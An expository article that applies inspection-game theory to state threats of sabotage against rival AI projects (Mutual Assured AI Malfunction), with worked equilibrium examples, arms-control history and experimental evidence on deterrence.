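# Inspection Games and the Observability Condition for Deterring AI Projects by Sabotage

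## Why a threat of sabotage depends on what can be seen

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a contest between two parties over a rule. The inspected party decides whether to break the rule, and the inspector, who cannot look everywhere all the time, decides whether or when to check. Game theorists built these models for arms control and nuclear safeguards, where one state wants to know whether another is hiding missiles or diverting uranium. A similar contest now comes up in debates about advanced AI, where several writers expect states to threaten sabotage against a rival whose AI project goes too far. A state can carry out that threat only if it can tell, early enough and without many mistakes, that the rival has gone too far.

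### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of the threat comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate every other state or lose control of the AI, and its rivals would have reason to fear both. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would disable the project before either could happen, and that a state expecting this would be more hesitant to seek dominance. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

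The main parties are the United States and China, each threatening the other's project while running its own. The clearest candidate for the forbidden act is an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, define as "fully autonomous AI research and development". AI that merely helps human researchers does not count. The worry is that many AI systems could engineer their own successors at machine speed, turning a small lead into an unassailable one. The sabotage threshold, called a "red line" in most of the literature, is the point beyond which a project would be sabotaged.

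In this scheme, a state escalates in steps. It starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. Next come open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers and, finally, wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons for escalating gradually: the rival gets a chance to back down, and the attacker learns whether a mild measure was enough. The later steps also depend on espionage, because a state that has learned nothing about a project by spying does not know whether to escalate or what to attack.

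Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates two claims, a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, because China would sabotage the attempt or threaten to. The recommendation is that the two countries should advance slowly together with the threat still in place. If the prediction is right, states will act on whatever intelligence they have, good or bad, and the recommendation is largely a plan for improving that intelligence.

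The original paper is fairly brief on how states can observe rival AI projects. It relies on espionage at first, then argues that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections and other forms of openness, "so they need not rely on espionage alone". It also calls for ways to distinguish a destabilizing project from a data center that only runs consumer services. It suggests inspections partly carried out by AI systems as a later aid, when AI development needs fewer computers or less concentration in one place. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the paper also lists location verification, which means confirming where chips are.

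MAIM requires better observation than nuclear deterrence did. A missile launch triggers nuclear retaliation, and Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the other side can see the missiles coming in time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM should not have to meet the standards of nuclear retaliation, because a rival acts preemptively, disrupting a project when it perceives an imminent threat rather than waiting for an attack. This is a fair answer to objections about retaliation, but it makes MAIM depend entirely on rivals' ability to perceive such a threat.

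### From a crossing to a response

Suppose a state does cross the threshold. The crossing has to leave some signal, such as heat from a building, a purchase of chips or a change in what a laboratory's staff are working on. Someone on the other side has to notice the signal. Analysts and leaders then have to judge that it means a crossing and not ordinary research. The response has to come while it can still help, the leaders have to be willing to order it at the price it will cost them, and the sabotage has to work. Each step presupposes the ones before it, so the chances multiply:

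chance of an effective response = P(signal) × P(noticed) × P(judged a crossing) × P(in time) × P(carried out) × P(works)

If every link held nine times in ten, to use an invented figure, the product would be about 0.53, and a violator would get away with it nearly half the time. Even if the leaders were certain to act and the sabotage were certain to work, the product would rise only to 0.66, because the first four links, which concern what the state sees and when, would still each hold only nine times in ten. Deterrence also depends on the rival's estimate of this product, whatever its true value, so a spy network that the rival does not suspect may catch a violation without having deterred it.

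The observability condition applies to this first part of the chain. It requires the threatening state to detect a crossing with high enough probability, raise few enough false alarms, and have enough time left to respond. The product does not account for false alarms, in which a signal starts the chain although no crossing has occurred. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service while Washington mistakes the purchases for a sprint to superintelligence.

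The observability condition has a precedent in arms control. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which abolished their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. A week later Paul Nitze, President Reagan's special adviser on arms control, said in an address preserved in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) that verification was meant to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond as necessary". He added that the ability to detect and respond would itself deter violations. Nitze conceded that the Soviets could hide a missile somewhere, but argued that it would do them little good because they could not test it, train troops to use it or maintain its bases without revealing themselves. A hidden AI project might or might not reveal itself in the same way, and much of the deterrent effect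 of a sabotage threat depends on whether it would.

Judgment is the easiest link in the chain to overlook. *Technology and politics*, a chapter in a 1985 book on verification by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns that a satellite photograph or a seismograph trace can at best identify suspicious activity. Deciding whether the activity is a violation is far more subjective, and the political mood affects it. For an example involving the INF Treaty, a February 1988 newspaper report in the same CIA file said that Pentagon officials were quarreling over how many SS-20 missiles the Soviet Union had. Moscow had declared 650, and the secretary of state accepted that number. Unnamed sources told the paper that the secretary of defense had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his own estimate. The officials disagreed even though they worked for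 the same government and the missiles were large and of a known type.

A vague threshold makes judgment harder still. Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness. They note that American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying the exact line, and that no rival has tested it. The comparison only partly supports them, because a power grid failure is obvious and the only open question is how severe the damage must be. The step from AI that assists researchers to AI that replaces them has no such obvious sign, and MIRI's essay expects it to come in increments too small for any one of them to justify an attack.

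A threat of sabotage also depends on the response window, the time between the start of a secret violation and the point when a response no longer helps. Abecassis thinks a recursion might finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months to years. Both figures are forecasts, since nobody has observed a recursion. A state could lengthen the window by setting the threshold earlier. MIRI's essay suggests setting it at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which are both easier to monitor, and acknowledges that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

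### Compute and the buildings that hold it

Such proposals need a way to measure size. Developers train an AI model by running it on a huge amount of data and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its output. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A compute threshold is a rule that takes effect above a stated amount, say 10^26 FLOP. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100, roughly 10^15 FLOP per second.

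The chips sit in data centers. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of the largest ones. It defines an AI data center as a cluster of nearby buildings that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. In late November 2026, the largest by power was Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle in Indiana, whose computing equipment drew 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) equates the power use of a 1,000-megawatt (one-gigawatt) site with that of about a million American homes. The largest by computing capacity was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, compared with 100,000 at the leading sites in mid-2024. The computing equipment at all 96 sites in the database draws a total of 15.1 gigawatts, excluding cooling and other overhead.

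A training run that used all of Colossus 2 at 40 percent of its peak speed would pass 10^26 FLOP in under three days and 10^27 in just under four weeks. An inspector who visited once a month could miss either run entirely. By contrast, among the sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, reaching one gigawatt took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction. A threshold on construction therefore leaves a much longer response window than a threshold on computation. But construction is also further removed from the feared outcome, and critics such as Arnold doubt that chips and data centers are reliable signs of progress toward superintelligence at all.

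### Satellites, spies and inspectors

A state can observe a rival's project in three ways, which differ in what they reveal and how easily the rival can block them.

National technical means are the satellites, sensors and similar intelligence that a state uses without the other side's cooperation. The phrase entered arms control with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. According to SIPRI's account of its history, no treaty of the period defined it. The United States did not want to list its more sensitive systems, and the Soviet Union probably had methods it preferred not to discuss. Under the treaties, each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. But each kept the right to obstruct spying on matters outside the treaty, which left a sensitive boundary between legitimate monitoring and espionage.

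Acceptance also depended on how hard a method was to block. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and at first objected to photographic satellites too, but quietly dropped the objection in 1963. SIPRI's chapter attributes this mainly to Moscow's realization that it would benefit from its own satellites, and partly to the difficulty of hiding from a camera in orbit. Telemetry, the data that a missile radios back during a test, is simple to encrypt, and the Soviets did so from the mid-1970s. An AI data center seems to resemble both cases. Its cooling equipment is hard to hide and lets Epoch AI estimate a large site's capacity from the air, although small or disguised sites are harder to find. The chips' computations are more like telemetry, because the owner can conceal them without changing anything visible from above.

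Espionage, through human agents or hacking, can reveal what cameras can't: what a training run is for, how well the model performs, and what the researchers plan next. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax", which helped their case, since lax security makes espionage easier. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that treats the threat of sabotage as one of several possible futures, observes that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI models away from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to look in and do damage. A laboratory that improved its defenses against terrorists and criminals could easily shut out rival states too, even if nobody meant this as a provocation.

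An inspection agreement gives inspectors a right to enter. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors could count missiles, watch their destruction, return to former bases at short notice and monitor the plant that had assembled the SS-20. But they had no right to inspect wherever and whenever they chose. Nitze said that only such a right, with no possibility of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, and that Washington had not wanted to grant Soviet inspectors the same right.

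For AI, it is also unclear how to get the agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because the threat needs a threshold that the state can monitor, and the state cannot monitor it until the inspections begin. Hendrycks and Khoja instead see a sequence in which deterrence starts from what states can find out on their own and develops into verification. This avoids the circularity if satellites and spies can police some cruder, earlier threshold well enough to start the process, but not if the only threshold worth having is a recursion inside a building.

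### An inspector without a right of access

Inspection games assume that inspection happens by agreement. Both sides know the rule, the inspector is allowed to enter, and a visit has a known chance of detecting an existing violation. A state that threatens sabotage may have to rely on its own intelligence alone, so it matters which parts of the model still apply without an agreement.

The core of an inspection game still applies when the rival has not agreed to be inspected. Satellites, agents and analysts are scarce, and a state that uses them to watch one site neglects another, so it still has to choose an inspection rate. The rival still has to weigh what it would gain by crossing the threshold against the chance of getting caught.

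The detection probability is less secure under a threat of sabotage than under a treaty. The inspected party in a treaty has usually promised not to conceal things from the monitors, but a state threatened with sabotage has made no such promise and can work to lower the probability. The inspector will not know how far it has succeeded. Announcing an inspection rate is also less effective. A treaty inspector can publish how often it will visit, and the other side can count the visits. A state can hardly publish how often it reads a laboratory's email, and the laboratory could not check the figure if it did.

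Evidence from secret sources is also hard to use publicly. The United States did not admit to photographing Soviet territory from space until 1978, and according to SIPRI's chapter, entrenched secrecy prevented the release of pictures that might have helped President Carter win ratification of the SALT II arms treaty. A government that bombed a data center based on a source it could not reveal would have to justify the attack to an audience harder to persuade than the Senate.

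For most purposes, then, results derived for treaty inspectors describe a favorable case for a state threatening sabotage. The one exception is that spies can look for undeclared sites, while treaty inspectors mostly visit declared ones.

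## How often to inspect, and how often the other side cheats

Close inspection is expensive, so a state that cannot watch all of a rival's AI industry at once has reason to do it only if it might find a violation. The rival, in turn, is tempted to cross the threshold only if it might go unobserved. Each side's best choice therefore depends on the other's, and an inspection game solves for both together.

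### Two players and four outcomes

The game covers a single period, just long enough for the inspected party to cross the sabotage threshold. The inspected party either complies or violates, and the inspector either inspects, at a cost of c, or does not. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. In the standard model, the penalty for a violation is something like a fine or a prison term. The version below adapts that model to a threat of sabotage.

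An inspection finds an existing violation with probability d. The inspector then orders sabotage, which works with probability s. The inspector loses K, including any harm from retaliation, whether or not the sabotage works. If it works, the violator loses b. If the inspector does not inspect, misses the violation, or fails in its sabotage, the violator gains g and the inspector loses L. Compliance without an inspection counts as zero for both sides. For now, inspections produce no false positives.

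| | Inspected party complies | Inspected party violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | Inspector: −c. Inspected party: 0 | Inspector: −L − c + d(sL − K). Inspected party: g − ds(g + b) |
| **Inspector does not inspect** | Inspector: 0. Inspected party: 0 | Inspector: −L. Inspected party: g |

In the top right cell, an inspected violation ends in successful sabotage with probability ds, so the violator gets −b with that probability and g otherwise, an average of g − ds(g + b). The inspector starts with a loss of L plus the cost of looking. With probability d it finds the violation and attacks, which reduces its loss by sL on average but adds K.

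Only comparisons within one side matter, such as g against b or K against L, because the two sides' payoffs are in different units. A g of 1 and an L of 100 would not mean that the inspector had a hundred times as much at stake.

Both sides prefer compliance to a violation that ends in sabotage, so the game is not a pure conflict. This preference is a standard assumption, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2016) traces to the game theorist Michael Maschler in 1966. For the inspector, even a violation it catches means the inspection regime has failed.

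### Why both sides have to be unpredictable

Suppose the inspector always inspects, and does it well enough that the inspected party expects to do worse by violating than by complying. The inspected party complies, so the inspector pays c for nothing and has reason to stop. Once it stops, the inspected party violates, and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, compare this to a penalty kick in soccer. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker chooses, and the kicker wants to shoot to the other side, so either would lose by being predictable.

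The only stable outcome is for both sides to randomize. The inspector inspects with probability p and the inspected party violates with probability q, where each probability leaves the other side indifferent between its two options. If either side strictly preferred one option, it would always take it, and the cycle would start again. In this outcome, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own probability.

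The inspected party gets zero from complying. From violating it expects g, less whatever inspection takes away, so it is indifferent when

g − p·d·s·(g + b) = 0, which gives **p·d·s = g/(g + b)**.

The left side, p·d·s, is the overall chance that a violation ends in successful sabotage. To deter, that chance must be at least g/(g + b). This minimum is 50 percent if the violator could gain as much as it could lose, and 80 percent if it could gain four times what it could lose.

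For the inspector, not looking costs qL on average. Looking costs c for certain, but it improves the outcome by d(sL − K) whenever there is a violation. The inspector is indifferent when

q·d·(sL − K) = c, which gives **q = c/(d(sL − K))**.

In equilibrium, each side acts with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its options. How often the inspector inspects therefore depends on the inspected party's gains and losses, and how often the inspected party cheats depends on the inspector's costs.

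A state considering one secret AI project decides once whether to violate, so it does not literally violate 5 percent of the time. Here q can stand for the inspector's estimate of the chance that the rival is cheating, and its equilibrium value is the level of suspicion at which the inspector is indifferent between looking closely and not. Similarly, p can stand for the rival's estimate of the chance that somebody is looking closely during the period that matters.

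### A worked example

Let g = b = 1, so that a violator gains as much from success as it loses from sabotage. Let an inspection detect a violation with probability d = 0.9, and let sabotage work with probability s = 0.8. The inspector loses L = 100 from an unanswered violation, K = 20 from an act of sabotage and c = 3 from an inspection. These numbers are invented and fairly favorable to the inspector.

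The required chance of successful sabotage is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Inspecting a violation leads to successful sabotage with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the inspection rate is 0.5/0.72, or about 0.69. The violation rate is 3/(0.9 × (80 − 20)) = 3/54, or about 0.056. The inspector's expected loss is the same whether or not it inspects, so it can be calculated from the case of not inspecting as 0.056 × 100, or about 5.6.

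| Change to the example | Inspection rate p | Violation rate q | Inspector's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.056 | 5.6 |
| Inspection costs half as much (c = 1.5) | 0.69 | 0.028 | 2.8 |
| Sabotage hurts the violator twice as much (b = 2) | 0.46 | 0.056 | 5.6 |
| Sabotage hurts twice as much and costs the inspector more (b = 2, K = 50) | 0.46 | 0.111 | 11.1 |
| Inspections are less reliable (d = 0.7) | 0.89 | 0.071 | 7.1 |
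| A violation is worth four times as much (g = 4) | 1 | 1 | 49 |

Halving the cost of inspection halves the violation rate, even though the inspector inspects as often as before. The rival cheats less because a smaller suspicion is now enough to make inspection worthwhile. Doubling the damage from sabotage has no effect on violations, but it lets the inspector reduce how often it inspects from 69 percent of the time to 46 percent.

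The fourth row is probably closer to how a harsher threat would work in practice. A missile strike on a data center does more damage than a corrupted training run, but it also exposes the attacker to more retaliation. If doubling b raises K from 20 to 50, the violation rate doubles. The inspector gains less from catching a violation when responding would do it more harm, so the rival can cheat more often before inspecting becomes worthwhile.

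### When inspection cannot deter

In the last row of the table, the threat of sabotage does not deter violations. With g = 4 and b = 1, deterrence requires sabotage to follow a violation at least 80 percent of the time, but even constant inspection achieves only 72 percent. A violator under constant inspection still expects 4 − 0.72 × 5 = 0.4, more than the 0 it gets by complying, so it always violates. The inspector still has reason to inspect and attack, because doing so cuts its expected loss from 100 to 49.

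This case matters for AI because the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction assumes that superintelligence could bring dominance over every other state. If g represents that dominance, it could be many times larger than the loss of some data centers. The inspector might threaten something worse, but with g = 4, the loss b has to exceed about 1.56 before constant inspection can deter. The inspector could instead improve its chances of seeing and disabling the project, but if the violator could gain ten times what it might lose, d·s would have to reach 0.91.

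The same inequality sets a minimum detection probability. Inspecting more often can make up for poor detection only until the inspector is inspecting all the time, so d must be at least g/((g + b)s). In the original example, that minimum is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. A state whose most thorough inspections would detect a violation only 60% of the time could not deter this rival at any inspection rate.

Inspection can also fail because the inspector cannot usefully act on what it finds. If sL is no more than K, the loss that sabotage can be expected to prevent is no greater than the loss it brings on the inspector. The inspector would not attack even if it were certain of a violation, so it has no reason to inspect. In the example this happens once K reaches 80. Inspection stops being worthwhile slightly earlier, at a K of about 76.7, because the small benefit from an attack no longer covers the cost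 of inspecting. The violation rate rises steeply as K approaches that level, from 5.6 percent when K is 20 to 17 percent at 60 and 67 percent at 75. A rival that can retaliate painfully can therefore weaken the threat of sabotage without hiding anything.

### Do harsher penalties reduce violations?

In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1990) concluded from the equilibrium that harsher penalties do not reduce crime. Tsebelis was arguing against the economic theory of crime associated with Gary Becker, in which a criminal weighs the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. Becker's theory treats the chance of punishment as fixed, so a harsher penalty reduces crime by making it less attractive. Tsebelis treated the police as players too. When penalties rise, the police don't need to patrol as much, and in equilibrium they cut back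 until crime is exactly as attractive as it was before.

If the result carried over to sabotage, states would waste effort by devising more frightening threats, and would do better to make monitoring cheaper and sabotage less damaging to themselves. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reached the same result in two more complicated models, one where each side is unsure about the other and one where the players have more than two options. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that Tsebelis's broader criticism, that policy analysis ignores strategic opponents, had "weathered the storm" of commentary.

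*Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) calls this result the "Payoff Irrelevance Proposition" and argues that it holds only under narrow conditions. The players must choose among separate options rather than along a continuous scale, and the change in payoffs must be small enough. The sabotage example shows why size matters. With g = 4 and b = 1, the rival violates for certain. Raising b to 2 lowers the required chance of sabotage from 80 percent to 67 percent, which inspection can achieve, and violations fall from 100 percent to 5.6 percent. Once the penalty is harsh enough to make deterrence possible, raising it further reduces inspections but not violations.

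The condition about a continuous scale is also awkward for AI, because a laboratory can automate slightly more or less of its research and use a few more or fewer undeclared chips, whereas the two-by-two game allows only a violation or none. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also showed that the proposition fails when the policy-maker moves first, as in announced commitment.

### What people do in the laboratory

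To play the equilibrium, each player has to know the other's payoffs and choose a probability that makes the other indifferent, although it gains nothing itself from choosing that exact probability. Heiko Rauhut, a sociologist, ran an experiment at the University of Leipzig to test whether people do this, and published the main results in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009).

The 196 participants first earned money in a quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half became inspectors, and they kept these roles for 30 rounds. In each round the computer randomly grouped two potential thieves with two inspectors. Either potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check on one potential thief, and received 10 points for uncovering a theft. Caught thieves paid a fine of 6 points in the mild condition and 25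 in the harsh one. Everyone played 15 rounds under each condition, and the order varied between sessions so that practice would not distort the comparison.

Inspection always uncovered a theft and the fine always followed, so d and s were both 1. Net of the 5 stolen points, a caught thief lost 1 point under the mild fine and 20 under the harsh one. The formula g/(g + b) gives inspection rates of 5/6, or 83 percent, under the mild fine and 5/25, or 20 percent, under the harsh one. The theft rate should have been 5/10, or 50 percent, under both fines.

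The harsher fine reduced inspections, as Tsebelis's argument implies, but it also reduced thefts. *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game* (Rauhut 2006) reports, in a preliminary analysis, that the harsh fine lowered the theft rate by 21 percentage points, where the theory predicted no change, and the inspection rate by 15 points, where the theory predicted 63. Inspectors checked less often than predicted when the fine was mild and more often than predicted when it was harsh, and the thieves noticed and adjusted.

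Rauhut and Junker tried to reproduce this behavior with simulated players who made mistakes, either in learning from past rounds or in choosing what to do. They concluded that people make both kinds of mistake, and that punishment deters because people are imperfectly rational. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) later tested the other half of the theory by varying the inspectors' incentives in a similar game with 200 people. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as predicted, but they also increased inspections, which the equilibrium rules out. In both experiments people responded to their own payoffs as well as the other side's.

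Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for people who break a rule with bonuses for people who keep it. They too found that fines deter. But they say standard theory predicts this, and also predicts that bonuses encourage violations. Both predictions make sense if the authority collects the fines and pays the bonuses itself. Fines then make catching a violator more valuable to the authority, and bonuses make an inspection more expensive whenever the other party has complied. In the sabotage example, suppose the inspector had to give the rival a reward costing 3 each time an inspection found nothing wrong. The rival would collect the reward for complying, and also for the one violation in ten that an inspection misses. The violation rate would rise from 5.6 percent to 6/56.7, or about 10.6 percent. A state that offered chips or trade in return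 for a clean inspection might want to fund the offer in a way that doesn't discourage its own inspectors from looking.

Governments have analysts to work out the other side's payoffs, and far more reason to get the answer right than students playing for a few euros. But Rauhut's participants learned only slowly, even with 30 rounds and immediate feedback, and a state facing its first real decision about sabotaging an AI project would have had no practice. The experiments therefore give some reason to expect that a harsher threat would reduce violations even where it would not in equilibrium, at least if carrying it out were no worse for the threatening state than carrying out a milder one.

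### Announcing the inspection rate

In the game so far, both sides choose at the same time. Suppose instead that the inspector publishes an inspection rate and commits to it before the inspected party chooses. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and Maschler proposed it in 1966.

In the example, the inspector announces a rate of 0.70, slightly above the threshold of 0.694. The other side's expected payoff from violating is now 1 − 0.70 × 0.72 × 2, which is just below zero, so it complies. With no violations and a loss of 3 per inspection, the inspector's expected loss is 0.70 × 3, or 2.1, compared with 5.6 before.

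Inspections are almost exactly as frequent with the announcement as without it. Of the original loss of 5.6, about 2.1 came from inspecting and the other 3.5 from violations and the sabotage that followed them. The announcement removes the 3.5 because it commits the inspector to keep inspecting even when it is sure the rival will comply. Without that commitment, an inspector sure of compliance would stop inspecting, so in equilibrium the rival has to violate now and then.

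At an inspection rate of exactly 0.694, the rival is indifferent between cheating and complying. Maschler simply assumed that an indifferent party would choose the option that suits the inspector. According to von Stengel, a better justification came from Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir in 1991. If the rival did anything but comply, the inspector could raise its rate slightly and make compliance strictly better for the rival, so compliance is the only response consistent with equilibrium.

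Von Stengel shows that the inspected party expects the same payoff with or without the announcement (zero in the example). Within the model, it therefore has no reason to resist an inspector who wants to commit, which is encouraging for anyone negotiating such an arrangement. The harsher penalty also becomes useful again. With b = 2, the inspector can announce a rate of 0.46, and the inspector's expected loss falls from 2.1 to 1.4.

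In a treaty, the inspector naturally goes first, because the other party has promised to comply and can hardly announce that it won't. A state under threat of sabotage has made no such promise, so it could openly declare that it was going to build superintelligence. But in the example this would only bring constant inspection, and the state would expect to lose 0.44. Where inspection is too weak to deter, an open declaration would do the state little harm.

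### Would a rival believe the announcement?

Once the rival complies, each inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 3, so the inspector could quietly skip a few. A rival that expects this will not believe an announced inspection rate of 0.70. Von Stengel notes that the result needs an inspector that can commit, since it would otherwise have no reason to inspect a party it knows is complying. Similarly, Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that the inspector announces its procedure before the game starts and that neither side can change its decision afterwards. They report that various international safeguards systems use this principle. Those systems have treaties and standing inspectorates behind them, and two rival states with neither would need another way to commit.

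Under a treaty, the rival can count visits, but counting is a weak check on a random schedule. An inspector that promises to visit each month with probability 0.8 would average 9.6 visits a year. If it secretly used 0.6, it would still make nine or more visits about 23 percent of the time, and the rival could not tell from one year's visits that anything was wrong. Von Stengel describes a better method, a "roulette wheel" or similar device that decides in each period whether to inspect, with a probability that the other side can verify. A treaty could set the frequency and provide for a public draw. The inspected party must not learn the result before it chooses whether to violate, but afterwards it can check that the inspector visited whenever the draw required it.

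A simpler solution is to inspect all the time. In the example this gives the inspector a loss of 3, somewhat more than the 2.1 of the ideal schedule but much less than the 5.6 of the game without commitment. Constant inspection is better than the game without commitment whenever inspection can deter at all, because the equilibrium loss is c × L/(d(sL − K)), which is larger than c since d(sL − K) is always smaller than L. Constant inspection is also easier to verify than a random schedule, and it leaves room for error, since the inspector in the example could miss 30 percent of its inspections and still deter. But it may not be possible. A camera can run continuously at one declared data center, but no state can closely observe every building in another country.

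States without a treaty can also make inspections so cheap that they don't need to commit. Skipping an inspection saves the inspector only c. A satellite already in orbit or a sensor already in place costs little to use again, so a rival has good reason to believe that its owner will keep using it. In the example, cutting c from 3 to about 1.1 lowers the inspector's expected loss to 2.1 without any announcement, not counting the cost of the equipment. Recruiting a new agent inside a laboratory doesn't get cheaper in this way, so a state that relies on spies for its threat will have more trouble convincing its rival that someone is always looking.

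Reputation can also replace an announcement under some conditions. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, modeled a single patient inspector facing a population of short-sighted offenders who learn imperfectly. The inspector gets the same payoff as if it could commit, because it has reason to accept the cost of inspections now to influence what offenders do later. A tax authority or a police force might be in this position. The model fits the United States and China less well, because both are long-lived, plan ahead and try to shape the other's expectations. The rival also cannot easily learn from secret inspections, and it may cross the threshold before it learns how often the other side inspects.

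The rival also has to believe that the inspector prefers compliance to a violation. In the original example the inspector does, losing 2.1 under compliance and about 65 from a certain violation at the same inspection rate. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi 2004) shows that the effect in its title can occur when the inspector moves first. This can happen if the inspector benefits so much from catching violators that it prefers to have some. Suppose that successful sabotage also benefited the inspector by crippling a competitor. If that benefit were worth more than 125, the inspector would do best to announce a rate slightly below the threshold and invite the violation. Two states competing for the lead in AI do benefit from each other's setbacks. A benefit that large is perhaps unlikely, because it would have to exceed the whole loss from an unanswered violation, but a suspicious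 rival might not rule it out.

An inspector can commit to inspecting without committing to sabotage. The model assumes that sabotage automatically follows detection, and in the example the inspector would want to carry it out, since sabotage lowers its payoff by 20 but prevents an average loss of 80. The rival may still doubt that the inspector's leaders would always give the order. It would then estimate its risk by multiplying the chance of detection, the chance that the order is given, and the chance that sabotage succeeds. With constant inspection, the rival in the example is deterred only if it believes that the order would come at least 69 percent of the time. At 60 percent, it expects to gain from a violation even though it knows that the inspector is watching.

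## Inspecting over time and detecting soon enough to respond

The game in the previous section lasted a single period. In a longer game, an inspector with a limited budget also has to decide when to inspect, while the inspected party can wait for a good moment to violate. Detecting a violation is also useful only if there is still time to respond.

### Few inspections, many periods

Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, wrote probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature, according to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020). Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) considers an inspector who can check only a few of a long series of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban, any of which could be a secret test. *On the Inspection Game* (Ferguson and Melolidakis) describes the same game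 as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler.

Suppose that n periods and r inspections remain. The inspected party can violate at most once, and it can count the inspections. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period but cannot detect an earlier one. The inspected party gets 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for complying throughout. The inspector gets the opposite, so this game is zero-sum, unlike the one in the previous section.

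Let V(n, r) be what the violator expects when both sides play as well as they can. If no inspections remain, it can violate safely, so V(n, 0) = 1. If the inspector has enough inspections for every remaining period, the rival complies and V is 0. In between, the violator's payoffs in the current period are:

| | Comply now | Violate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect now** | V(n − 1, r − 1) | −1 |
| **Do not inspect now** | V(n − 1, r) | 1 |

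The entries in the left column are the values of shorter games, so one can solve the shortest game first and work upward. Write A for the top left entry and B for the bottom left one. Making the rival indifferent between its two options gives

**V(n, r) = (A + B)/(A − B + 2)**.

The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. If the inspector checks in the first period and the rival has complied, no inspection is left for the second, so A = 1. If the inspector waits, it can inspect in the second period, so B = 0. Let p be the probability that the inspector checks in the first period. The rival expects p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p if it complies in that period and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p if it violates. These are equal at p = 1/3, where the game is worth 1/3 to the rival. The inspector therefore waits with probability 2/3, because an unused inspection still protects the second period.

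Von Stengel gives a formula that replaces the step-by-step calculation. With these payoffs, V(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n − 1, divided by the number of ways to choose at most r items from n. For a year of monthly periods it gives these values:

| Inspections in twelve months | Chance of inspecting in the first month | Violator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
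| 3 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

With the same payoffs and perfect inspections, deterrence in the one-period game requires an inspection rate of only one half. Six visits in twelve months also average one half, but the rival still expects to gain 0.18 because it can count the visits. If the inspector happens to use all six early, the rival can wait and then violate safely.

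Suppose a treaty instead used the public draw described in the previous section, with a one-half chance of a visit each month and no fixed total. The inspector would still average six visits a year, but the rival would have no safe month to wait for and could not expect to gain. The inspectorate would need spare capacity, because the draw would require eight or more visits in about one year out of five.

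Announced commitment prevented all violations in the one-period game, but it is less effective for an inspector with a fixed number of inspections. In von Stengel's version, the rival complies while any inspections remain and violates once they run out. In the two-period example, the rival violates whenever the inspector checks in the first period, which happens one time in three. A state that watches through satellites and spies is better off in this one respect, because its rival can't see when the inspections have run out.

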